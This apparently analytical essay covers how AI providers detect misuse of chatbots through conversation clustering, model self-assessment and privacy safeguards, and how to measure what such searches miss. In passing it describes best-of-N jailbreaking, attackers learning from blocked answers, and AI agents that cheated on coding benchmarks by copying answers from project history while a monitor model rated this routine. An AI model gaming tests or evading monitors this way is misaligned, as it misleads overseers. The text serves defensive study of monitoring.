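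Staff compared the summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. The evidence for the reports on users is weaker. Reviewers read a report first and opened the underlying interactions only if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation. This procedure reveals false alarms but can't measure recall, because reviewers would miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

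The method is suited to finding a rare offender who uses the system a lot, because it doesn't need anyone else to behave the same way. It is less suited to finding someone who asks one veiled question. It would probably also miss the four hundred spam accounts from the first section if each got its own report about an interest in kitchen renovation. Sumers and colleagues describe Clio as the complement, because it covers many users but in less depth.

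### Self-assessment

Summarising every conversation takes a lot of compute because a model has to read each one again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, avoid most of that computation by asking the model that has just answered. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look at it, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The model's intermediate results for the whole conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

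On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures are measured against another classifier, so 78% isn't the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, for example, self-assessment catches at least 62% (0.78 × 80%). It would catch 82% if it also flagged every harmful conversation the stronger classifier missed, but that is unlikely if both tend to miss the same ones.

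According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then through reinforcement learning that compared the two models' priority scores. Claude will therefore probably repeat the stronger model's mistakes, including missing the same harms.

In a more encouraging experiment, described by 凤凰网, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing harm. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and 90% or higher. So the method doesn't need a labelled example of every harm. But Claude already knew a lot about fraud from its general training, so the test can't show how it would handle a harm that nobody had written about.

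Assessment quality depends heavily on model size. In a comparison of four sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The model that answers also does the assessing, so people who use a small model get much weaker monitoring.

The system silently collects flags from the assessments, groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to Anthropic's safety team. Anthropic doesn't use the assessments to block answers. When it tested blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could learn from each block what to change. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic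 reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit.

The result is important, but 100,000 violations are not a small category. Someone who asks one question about a hidden tag would produce at most one flag. In a million conversations, a 1% false-positive rate gives about 10,000 false flags, so a reviewer would probably read that person's flag only if it had a high priority score.

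### Cost and openness to unlisted harms

Checking every conversation now takes much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an earlier system whose separate classifiers added 23% to computation, whereas self-assessment adds less than 2%. Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, which isn't directly comparable but includes having a model read each conversation again. Clio keeps this affordable by working on samples, which can miss a rare category completely. Self-assessment covers every conversation, and it is even feasible to re-read them all afterward. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one in 110,000 if the headline's 133 million is the right denominator.

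That search could find only the harmful biological content its prompt specified. Hierarchical summarisation and self-assessment can flag harms outside a list, but a model still has to recognise that something is wrong. Clustering doesn't depend on this, so it is still better for finding large, innocent-looking patterns such as the four hundred kitchen-renovation requests. For finding a handful of recognisably harmful requests, using a model to read everything is cheaper and more likely to succeed.

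A team could also cluster the one-sentence explanations from self-assessment, which would then act as a screen and also supply the summaries. Several flagged requests to track different ex-partners might form a visible group, even if no single account had enough flags to attract attention. The group would contain only requests that Claude had recognised as potentially harmful, so it would probably still miss the person who asked how to stop a tag from rattling.

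## What clustering has found in conversations with AI models

The best evidence that clustering can expose large, innocent-looking patterns comes from accounts that Anthropic removed in 2024 after noticing their activity through Clio. Anthropic has reported more cases since then, but they are harder to interpret because it rarely says which tool it used to find each one.

### Three enforcement cases from 2024

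In the first case that Tamkin and colleagues describe, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's Usage Policy, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, which the policy forbids. Staff removed the accounts.

The second case was a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same complex prompt structure. Here each conversation broke the rules on its own, since the policy prohibits explicit content. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A classifier could have flagged every conversation without showing that they were connected.

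In the third case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts suggested policy violations, and staff found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. This is a weaker example of what text clustering can do. A reseller's customers may ask about anything, so their conversations may not resemble each other, and the volume of traffic alone might have revealed the accounts.

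All three operations were high in volume, and the decisive evidence was a pattern across many conversations. Clio was also better than simple text matching, which would have missed the formats that several operations used. Simple text matching is a fairly weak baseline, though, and Tamkin and colleagues don't compare Clio with methods that use sign-up times, payment details or network addresses, which can also connect accounts.

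They also don't give the number of accounts in each case or say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so an outsider can't tell how many clusters staff had to investigate to find one real case. Because an innocent person can end up in a suspicious cluster, Anthropic did not ban or restrict accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster alone.

### A product launch and an election

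Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024, for example, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff had tested the feature but doubted they had thought of every risk, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used it. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped the safety team refine its protections and act against some accounts. They don't say what those accounts had done, so it isn't clear whether Clio revealed a new kind of harm or more examples of a known one.

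Anthropic gives more detail about its use of Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections, which it calls Clio's first election-related application. The safety team screened for conversations about politics and voting, then reviewed the clusters for harms nobody had anticipated. Many clusters were harmless, such as "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes". Staff examined others more closely, often by running Clio again on a narrower set of conversations and sometimes by reading a limited number of them.

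Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material. The Usage Policy already prohibited this, so a search for unknown harms mostly found one that was already known. That is still useful, because a safety team can't learn from a written rule how people are breaking it. But it is much weaker evidence that clustering can discover harms nobody has listed.

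### An audit of the safety classifiers

Clusters can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers that a company already uses. In a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of each cluster's conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged with the cluster's average concern score, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

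The clusters on which the two measures disagreed were the most useful ones. A high flag rate with a low concern score suggested false alarms, and Tamkin and colleagues found several kinds:

- **Résumés and job applications:** These contain a lot of personal information, which may have made them look like attempts to target or track someone.
- **Programming questions related to security or networking:** The classifiers mistook several clusters of these for harmful requests.
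- **Dungeons & Dragons statistics:** Descriptions of a character's weapons and damage scores set off the classifiers although the combat was part of a game.
- **Profile pictures:** People choosing a headshot were also flagged too often.

An engineer reading a long list of false alarms in random order might take a while to notice that résumés keep appearing. Clustering puts the résumés together, which makes the pattern obvious and gives the engineer a set of examples for correcting the classifier.

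The opposite disagreement, a high concern score with a low flag rate, suggested that the classifiers had missed violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, although the policy covers these too. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. If every conversation in those clusters deserved a flag, the classifiers missed 40% and 69% of them. A missed flag doesn't mean Claude produced the content, because it may have refused or another safeguard may have stopped it.

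This method depends on the concern score, which Tamkin and colleagues treated as the ground truth. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the classifiers both rate a harmful activity as harmless, its cluster scores low on both measures and looks like a success. The published misses were all sexual or violent material that the classifiers were already supposed to catch. The audit was therefore good at finding gaps in the coverage of known harms, but had little chance of finding a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

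### The 2026 midterm elections

Two years later, Anthropic used the renamed system, Anthropic Insights, to study a week of conversations before the US midterms. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives the results as percentages. The last column below converts them into numbers of conversations, assuming that the sample of 250,000 was drawn at random from US conversations on Claude.ai.

| Subject of the conversation | Share | Number in 250,000 |
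|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking Claude whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that violated the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

On that assumption, the violation rate is based on about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%. The result suggests that the method raised few false alarms, because wrongly flagging just one in 10,000 harmless conversations would have produced about 25 false violations. But it could have missed many real violations; the published percentages don't include an estimate of recall.

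The violation rate probably comes from classification rather than clustering. Anthropic Insights can also classify every conversation using a multiple-choice question and count the answers. Five conversations would be unlikely to form their own cluster, and the rules they broke existed before the analysis.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample. People mostly wanted information, but in less prominent contests, such as judicial races, they were much more likely to ask for help choosing. Anthropic also says that misuse remained rare. If violations had stayed at about one in 255 election conversations, they would have risen to roughly 0.02% of all US conversations that day, so misuse could have increased greatly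 and still been rare.

The 2024 and 2026 results don't show whether election misuse rose or fell, because only the October 2026 analysis gives a rate. Tamkin and colleagues describe the kinds of activity that Anthropic removed, but the 2026 analysis doesn't give details of the violations.

### A pilot for outside researchers

Until 2026, Anthropic staff chose which questions to study with Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but did not see any of the conversations.

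The studies weren't searches for misuse. Stanford researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, and that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. Early results from Oxford link people's feelings to Claude's behaviour; for example, people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

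These findings depend on Claude's answers to questions about each conversation, and the answers are harder to trust when the question calls for judgement. Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to the topics of conversations and shouldn't be used to support clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. METR checked Claude's time estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated.

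The pilot also showed how a badly worded question can produce convincing but false clusters. The researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat dataset, where they could read the original conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one set of answers from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had distorted them.

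Questions about harm are especially risky. If analysts ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", it will find a problem in every one. The cluster names can then exaggerate these problems further. Anthropic's examples are legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer described as overconfident because it lacked a caveat. An analyst who took these names at face value would think misconduct was common.

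Some clusters described real violations of Anthropic's rules, although the studies had other aims. Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its safety team and let the researchers see most of these clusters, but it withheld or edited those that explained how people had got around Claude's safeguards. In total, it redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, covering about 3% to 4% of conversations. Those percentages don't measure how often people evade the safeguards, because Anthropic also reviewed the clusters for quality and privacy, and a cluster can contain conversations that don't fit its name.

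### The September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage and fraud to weapons development. It doesn't credit any case to Clio, Anthropic Insights or text clustering, which suggests that clustering isn't now a major source of enforcement cases. The report does mention "clusters" of accounts, but this is the usual term in threat investigations for accounts that seem to belong to the same operation.

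| Operation | What the requests had in common | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | A tip from OpenAI |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | The same talking points in daily radio content | A tip from outside investigators |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Fixed batches of headlines, stories and image prompts from 29 accounts | Internal investigations |
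| About 70 fake news sites linked to a French advertising agency | One fixed output format | Continuing investigations into influence operations in the region |
| Research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | Only a grant application at first | A biological safety classifier |

Clustering could plausibly have found some of these operations, such as the 29 accounts in Bangladesh, which repeatedly sent requests with the same structure, as the role-play accounts of 2024 did. Anthropic may also have used clustering in some of its "internal investigations" without mentioning it. The report doesn't show how much clustering contributed, but it gives no evidence that clustering found most of the cases.

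A network of dating apps shows both the appeal of clustering and its limits. Over two weeks in April 2026, its operators used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their service as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like instructions for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Clustering could have grouped the conversations, but it might have put them with those of honest companion apps, because the text Claude received didn't include what the apps told their customers.

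In other cases, there was even less for clustering to detect. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane. A consultant in Mali used one subscription to build a national surveillance platform. Detecting such cases requires connecting the requests within one account, which hierarchical summarisation is designed to do.

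Anthropic also relies heavily on evidence from outside the text. It uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks that resell access to Claude, a kind of abuse that Clio helped uncover in 2024. By 2026, some of these networks were using thousands of fraudulent accounts. In an analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic credits both automated safeguards and investigations by its threat team. Either could include clustering, but Anthropic doesn't specifically credit it.

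### Other companies and independent researchers

Anthropic isn't the only company that analyses chatbot conversations in bulk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) cites systems from several providers, but describes Clio as the only well-documented one with strong privacy claims. Much less is publicly known about how the others work, so the lack of published safety cases is weak evidence that no other company has found misuse this way.

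Much of the published work from other companies sorts conversations into a fixed list of categories. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to assign messages to predefined topics, such as writing or technical help. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) matched Copilot conversations to work activities from a US government database of occupations. Fixed lists make it easy to compare one month with the next, but they are a poor way to discover a new scam, which would probably be counted under "writing" or "other".

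Some researchers start by deriving a list of categories from conversations. Tamkin and colleagues cite a study that identified 25 broad categories of use in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and an OpenAI study of bias that drew 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. Such lists can include uses that nobody had predicted, but a rare kind of misuse is unlikely to get its own category when only 25 or 66 categories cover all traffic.

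Google researchers developed Urania, a system that groups and summarises conversations under a formal privacy guarantee. Its main contribution is that guarantee, which Clio lacks. Urania has no published enforcement cases like Anthropic's.

Independent researchers can cluster public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both. WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS had more conversations in which people tested a model's abilities and limits. These differences make public data a poor guide to misuse on a commercial service. People who know their conversations will be published may also avoid using the chatbot for a crime.

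### What minimum sizes hide

An outside researcher who studies Claude's traffic through Clio still can't see groups smaller than its minimum sizes. If the minimum were 50 accounts, Clio would hide a cluster of 30 people with the same rare illness, as it should, but it would also hide a cluster of 30 people running the same scam. A cluster of 10,000 conversations would be hidden too if they all came from one account.

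Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release separately. This keeps more conversations in the data, but the combined cluster may contain several different activities and need a vague name. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that because the summaries leave out names, Clio may miss clusters about particular public figures or organisations. Many fake statements attributed to one candidate, for instance, might look like general political writing.

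Clio's safety runs drop the minimum cluster sizes and the final check that removes clusters with private information. In place of these privacy protections, Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff. They can trace the results back to individual accounts, which the safety team needs in order to remove anyone. A safety run can still miss a small group because of the clustering itself, but not because of a minimum size.

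Under this arrangement, outsiders get the safer but less informative version of the data. They can study common behaviour independently, but they depend on Anthropic to report harms that involve only a few accounts.

### Differential privacy

A minimum size is a rule of thumb, because even a large cluster can have a description that gives someone away. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing one person's data should barely change the probability of any published result. A randomised procedure M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if

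P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one person can make a result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A reader who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether any particular person was in the data.

The same guarantee limits what a system can reveal about a small group. If k people are added one after another, each can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, so together they can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose a system should publish a cluster about a scam if the scam is present, and should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of publishing it if nobody is running it. That chance has to be tiny because a system could invent any number of scams. With five scammers and ε = 1, the probability of publishing the cluster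 is at most

e^5 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.015%

So the system will almost certainly publish nothing about them. For a 90% chance of publishing the cluster, k must be at least ln(900,000) / ε, or about 13.7 / ε.

| ε | Most that one person can multiply a probability by | Fewest people needed for a 90% chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |

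These are the minimums for any design under this definition. A real system would usually need more people because it has to divide ε among the steps that use the data, such as forming and describing the clusters. Some systems use a looser definition with a small extra allowance, δ, but this changes the numbers little if δ is far below one in a million.

Under differential privacy, counting a category chosen in advance is much easier than discovering a new one. A standard method adds random noise to the count and publishes the result. With ε = 1, the noise typically shifts the count by one or two. If the analyst raises an alarm whenever the noisy count exceeds 3, five scammers will trigger it 93% of the time, and zero scammers will trigger it 2.5% of the time. That may be good enough for one known scam, but across a million possible scams, the same rule would produce about 25,000 false alarms.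 Small categories that nobody has listed are therefore especially hard to discover.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a person. If the system treats every account as a separate person, an operator with 400 accounts can easily produce a visible cluster, while someone who does the same thing from one account stays hidden, however many conversations they have.

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal privacy guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces detailed descriptions in ordinary language. Urania avoids this problem by having a language model write descriptions from keywords selected under differential privacy. The descriptions can contain only what passes that selection, so they are likely to omit details that only a few people mention. Such a guarantee would be unsuitable for enforcement, because staff have to identify the accounts involved.

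### The pilot's privacy audit

Anthropic has no formal guarantee of privacy, so it has to test whether its protections work. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues audited the output from 5,000 conversations and found no clusters containing private data. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish and a description of the risks it wanted to prevent. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone.

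The standard required that the released data not let a determined outsider single out one person, link the data to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. It also covered the risk of exposing a small group, such as the members of a local congregation, or an organisation's unannounced plans. The specialists couldn't identify any users and found no violation of the standard.

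They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the cluster's description kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't consider this a violation, since the software had many unrelated users and the link exposed none of them.

The pilot's audit tested one set of published clusters against outsiders who had no influence over the conversations. Annamalai and colleagues separately tested a local copy of Clio and found that planted conversations can make cluster summaries leak private details. They argue that the audit doesn't rule this out.

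Readers can also work out small numbers that a system has hidden. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium. The system leaves out the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps to expose a person, a small group or an organisation.

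In response to the finding about the software project, Anthropic plans to change how it writes cluster descriptions and to raise the minimum number of users substantially. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, for example, outside researchers would no longer see a scam run from 300 accounts in the data they receive, although Anthropic's safety staff still could.

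## What it means when no dangerous cluster appears

Suppose a safety team clusters 100,000 conversations, reads every cluster name and finds nothing dangerous. It might then report that the traffic contains no dangerous category. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The data covered the traffic in which the category occurs.
2. The sample held enough cases.
3. The cases formed a group.
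4. The group's name revealed the danger.
5. Someone looked at the group and recognised what it was.

If any of these is false, the team can find no dangerous cluster even though the category exists. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, Clio, "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors".

Finding no dangerous cluster is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how likely the team was to find the category if it existed. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain scam is in the traffic. Finding no such cluster lowers that chance to about 0.6% if a run would detect the scam 95% of the time, but only to about 7% if a run would detect it 30% of the time. A 30% detection rate is realistic, because five independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 33% of the time.

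### Traffic that nobody clusters

Clio's safety runs in 2024 excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Under such an agreement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. A classifier can still check these conversations because it needs only one at a time, but clustering needs a stored collection to compare. We therefore learn nothing about these accounts when clustering finds no dangerous group.

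Anthropic narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the rule, described in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Zero-retention agreements still apply to other models. One reason for the rule is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly altered versions of the same request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Clustering should be good at catching this, but only if someone has kept the prompts.

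Many business customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. Eligible customers get zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system is ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor traffic without retaining it.

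Such systems improve coverage but change who examines the requests. Suppose a thief has stolen credentials from 40 companies and sends ten requests through each. Each company could see at most ten odd requests, and only someone able to compare requests across companies would see a pattern of 400. Anthropic doesn't say whether its automated monitoring makes that comparison.

Leaving out trusted organisations may not matter much, because misuse is probably rarer among them than among anonymous users, but the team can't check this from the data it has. If the excluded accounts produce a fifth of all traffic, even a perfect search of the rest leaves that fifth unexamined.

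### From the sample to the reader

The second premise can be checked with arithmetic, and if it fails, a larger sample can fix it. The third is harder to satisfy, because a scattered or disguised category may not form a cluster however large the sample is. The fourth often fails when harmful conversations are a small minority of their cluster, because an accurate cluster name describes the majority.

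The fifth can fail even when someone reads the right text. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, studied AI agents that cheated on programming tests. Some agents looked through a project's history, found the correct answer and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model rated it non-suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. A human analyst who opens a cluster about hidden tags in cars could make the same mistake.

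### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for how common something could still be after a search has found no cases. If a category has prevalence p and the analyst would recognise every case, the chance of finding none in n random texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a search of 100,000 texts finds no cases, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is 3 in 100,000. If the prevalence were higher, the search would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

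If the analyst would recognise only a share r of the cases, a random text is a recognised case with probability rp, and the upper limit on p becomes 3 / (rn). With n = 100,000 and r = 0.5, the limit is 6 in 100,000. On a service with a million conversations a day, up to 60 a day could belong to the category.

This version of the rule suits a method that judges texts one by one, but clustering usually needs several cases to produce a noticeable cluster. Suppose a recognisable cluster always forms when there are at least ten cases, and never with fewer. A clean result then shows only that fewer than ten cases reached the group. The 3 in the formula becomes 15.7, because a sample that contains 15.7 cases on average has a 5% chance of containing nine or fewer. The table gives the limits for a clean run on 100,000 conversations, converted to cases per day on a service that handles a million conversations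 a day.

| Cases needed for a recognisable cluster | Number that replaces 3 | Possible cases per day if every case reaches the group | Possible cases per day if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 157 | 314 |
| 50 | 62.2 | 622 | 1,243 |
| 100 | 117.0 | 1,170 | 2,340 |

Even these limits are too low, because they hold only if the method misses cases independently of each other, and clustering can miss a whole category at once. If the embedding model places every case among harmless texts, r is zero and there is no upper limit. If instead the analyst has a 10% chance of overlooking the cluster's name, the run has at least a 10% chance of finding nothing, however common the category is, so a single clean run can't support any 95% limit. A second reader who makes independent mistakes would reduce the chance of overlooking the name to 1%.

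### Measuring recall by planting known categories

All of these limits depend on recall, and a team can't work out its recall from a run that found nothing. It can measure recall by planting cases that it knows about:

1. Choose several kinds of misuse, including some that are scattered or disguised.
2. Add a set number of cases of one kind to a sample of ordinary conversations, before the summarising step.
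3. Run the whole pipeline and have an analyst look for anything dangerous.
4. Repeat with different cases, seeds and numbers of cases, and plot the share of successful runs against the number planted.

The results for one category might look like this invented example:

| Cases planted among 100,000 conversations | Runs in which the analyst found them, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 100 | 13 |
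| 300 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 20 |

A run that finds no dangerous cluster would then be good evidence against a dangerous category with 300 cases in a sample of 100,000 conversations, but almost no evidence against one with 30. On a service with a million conversations a day, 300 cases in that sample would correspond to 3,000 a day.

The rule of three also applies to the test itself. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. To show that the pipeline finds a category at least 95% of the time, the team needs 59 successful runs in a row.

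An analyst who knows that every sample contains a planted category will look harder than usual and may report anything odd. Some samples should therefore contain no planted cases, and the team should count false discoveries too. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a study of how research fields are organised, does this with synthetic collections of documents, reporting how often the method finds the planted structure and how often it finds structure that isn't there.

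Planted cases are often easier to find than real ones. If a language model writes 100 stalking requests from one prompt, they will probably resemble each other and cluster well. Real cases from past investigations are more varied, but they include only those that somebody managed to find. The curve therefore probably overstates recall for a new kind of misuse.

### Clio's synthetic test

The closest thing to such a test in the 2024 paper on Clio is the evaluation on artificial conversations mentioned earlier. Clio scored 94% on ordinary subjects and 84% on concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues listed broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude invent narrower subjects within each and write the conversations. They varied length and tone and spread the ordinary conversations evenly over 15 languages. The concerning set was about as large as the ordinary one and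 had 18 categories, such as making illegal drugs.

Clio summarised and clustered each set without seeing the categories. It then received the list of true categories and assigned each cluster to the best match. Random guessing would have scored 5% on the ordinary set. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on the concerning set partly to overlapping categories and partly to poorer data, because Claude tended not to write harmful examples.

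These scores are good evidence that Clio can describe the main contents of a corpus, but weak evidence about rare misuse, because nothing in the description of the data suggests that any category was rare. The categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each, and academic cheating had 763, or 3.9% of its set.

Clio didn't completely lose any of the 20 large categories in the ordinary set. The 94% accuracy isn't enough to show this, because an average category is only 5% of the set. But for the English conversations, the average F1 score, with each category counted equally, was 0.954. If any category had scored zero, the average could have been at most 0.95.

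The scoring is also lenient about small groups. If Clio merged a narrow subject with another from the same broad category, the conversations still counted as correct. Because Clio received the true categories before the final step, the score doesn't measure whether it would have discovered them. In a separate test without the list, Clio's largest group for the cheating requests was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection", which is encouraging. But every conversation in that set was about something concerning, so the cheating requests weren't mixed with harmless traffic.

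An analyst could build a harder test from Tamkin and colleagues' two sets. They could add 20 of the cheating requests to the 19,476 ordinary conversations (0.1% of the total) and check whether any cluster name mentioned cheating. Repeating this with 5, 50 and 200 requests would show how detection varies with the number of requests.

### Tests with rarer targets

Published tests with rare categories usually cover only one size of rare category. *A Rare Topic Discovery Model for Short Texts* (2022) compares methods on web-search snippets with one scarce topic. It scores them by purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster.

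| Method | Purity on the scarce topic | Purity on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.750 | 0.703 |
| WNTM, based on a network of words | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| CWIBTD, the paper's own method | 0.963 | 0.686 |

The method that did best on the scarce topic did worst overall, so a team that chose by overall score would have picked the worst method for finding rare content. The methods are old and the results measure purity rather than recall, but the same reversal could happen with newer systems.

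Many other tests don't include a rare category. In the artificial corpora that Magsarjav and colleagues used to compare repeatability with accuracy, each of the ten topics accounted for about a tenth of the text. *CanaryBench* (2026) plants markers in synthetic conversations before clustering them, but it does so to measure whether private details leak into the summaries. In one configuration, 60% of the 3,000 conversations contain a marker.

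*Hodoscope*, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of rare misuse. It summarises and embeds the individual actions of AI agents, then looks for regions where the actions of one group, such as all the runs of one model, are much denser than those of the others. It found a previously unknown flaw in a programming benchmark that let agents copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

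On two benchmarks with known exploits, Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

| Order in which the reviewer reads | ImpossibleBench (cheating in 1.1% of actions) | SWE-bench (2.0% of actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 4 | 3 |
| Least typical of other groups' HDBSCAN clusters | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 91 | 29 |

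HDBSCAN did worse than random reading on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the known answers to choose its best minimum cluster size. It could detect actions that were unusual for the other groups, but could not distinguish one-off oddities from parts of a concentrated pattern.

Hodoscope's results are impressive, but they involved cheating in 1.1% of actions, which is 1,100 times the rate of the tracking requests in the earlier example. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The tool also needs a comparison group that misbehaves less, which is easier to find among AI models than among a chatbot's users.

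A team can also estimate what its method misses by reading a random sample. For *In your own words* (2026), Wang, Saperstein and Pierson tested a system that extracts 32 themes from people's descriptions of their race, gender or sexual orientation. They read 100 random responses on each subject, looking for content the themes didn't cover. Most of the missed content appeared in 1% to 10% of the responses. Experiences of racial discrimination, for example, appeared in 5%. Asking for 64 themes recovered many of the omissions but also produced more duplicates. By the rule of three, content that doesn't appear in 100 responses could still occur in 3% of all responses, so a sample this small can't rule out rare misuse.

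A language model can look for the omissions more cheaply but less dependably. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) used three models to count the themes in newsgroup posts that were missing from a topic's keywords. With 100 topics, Qwen rated BERTopic's coverage of the posts best, while Mistral and Llama rated LDA's best.

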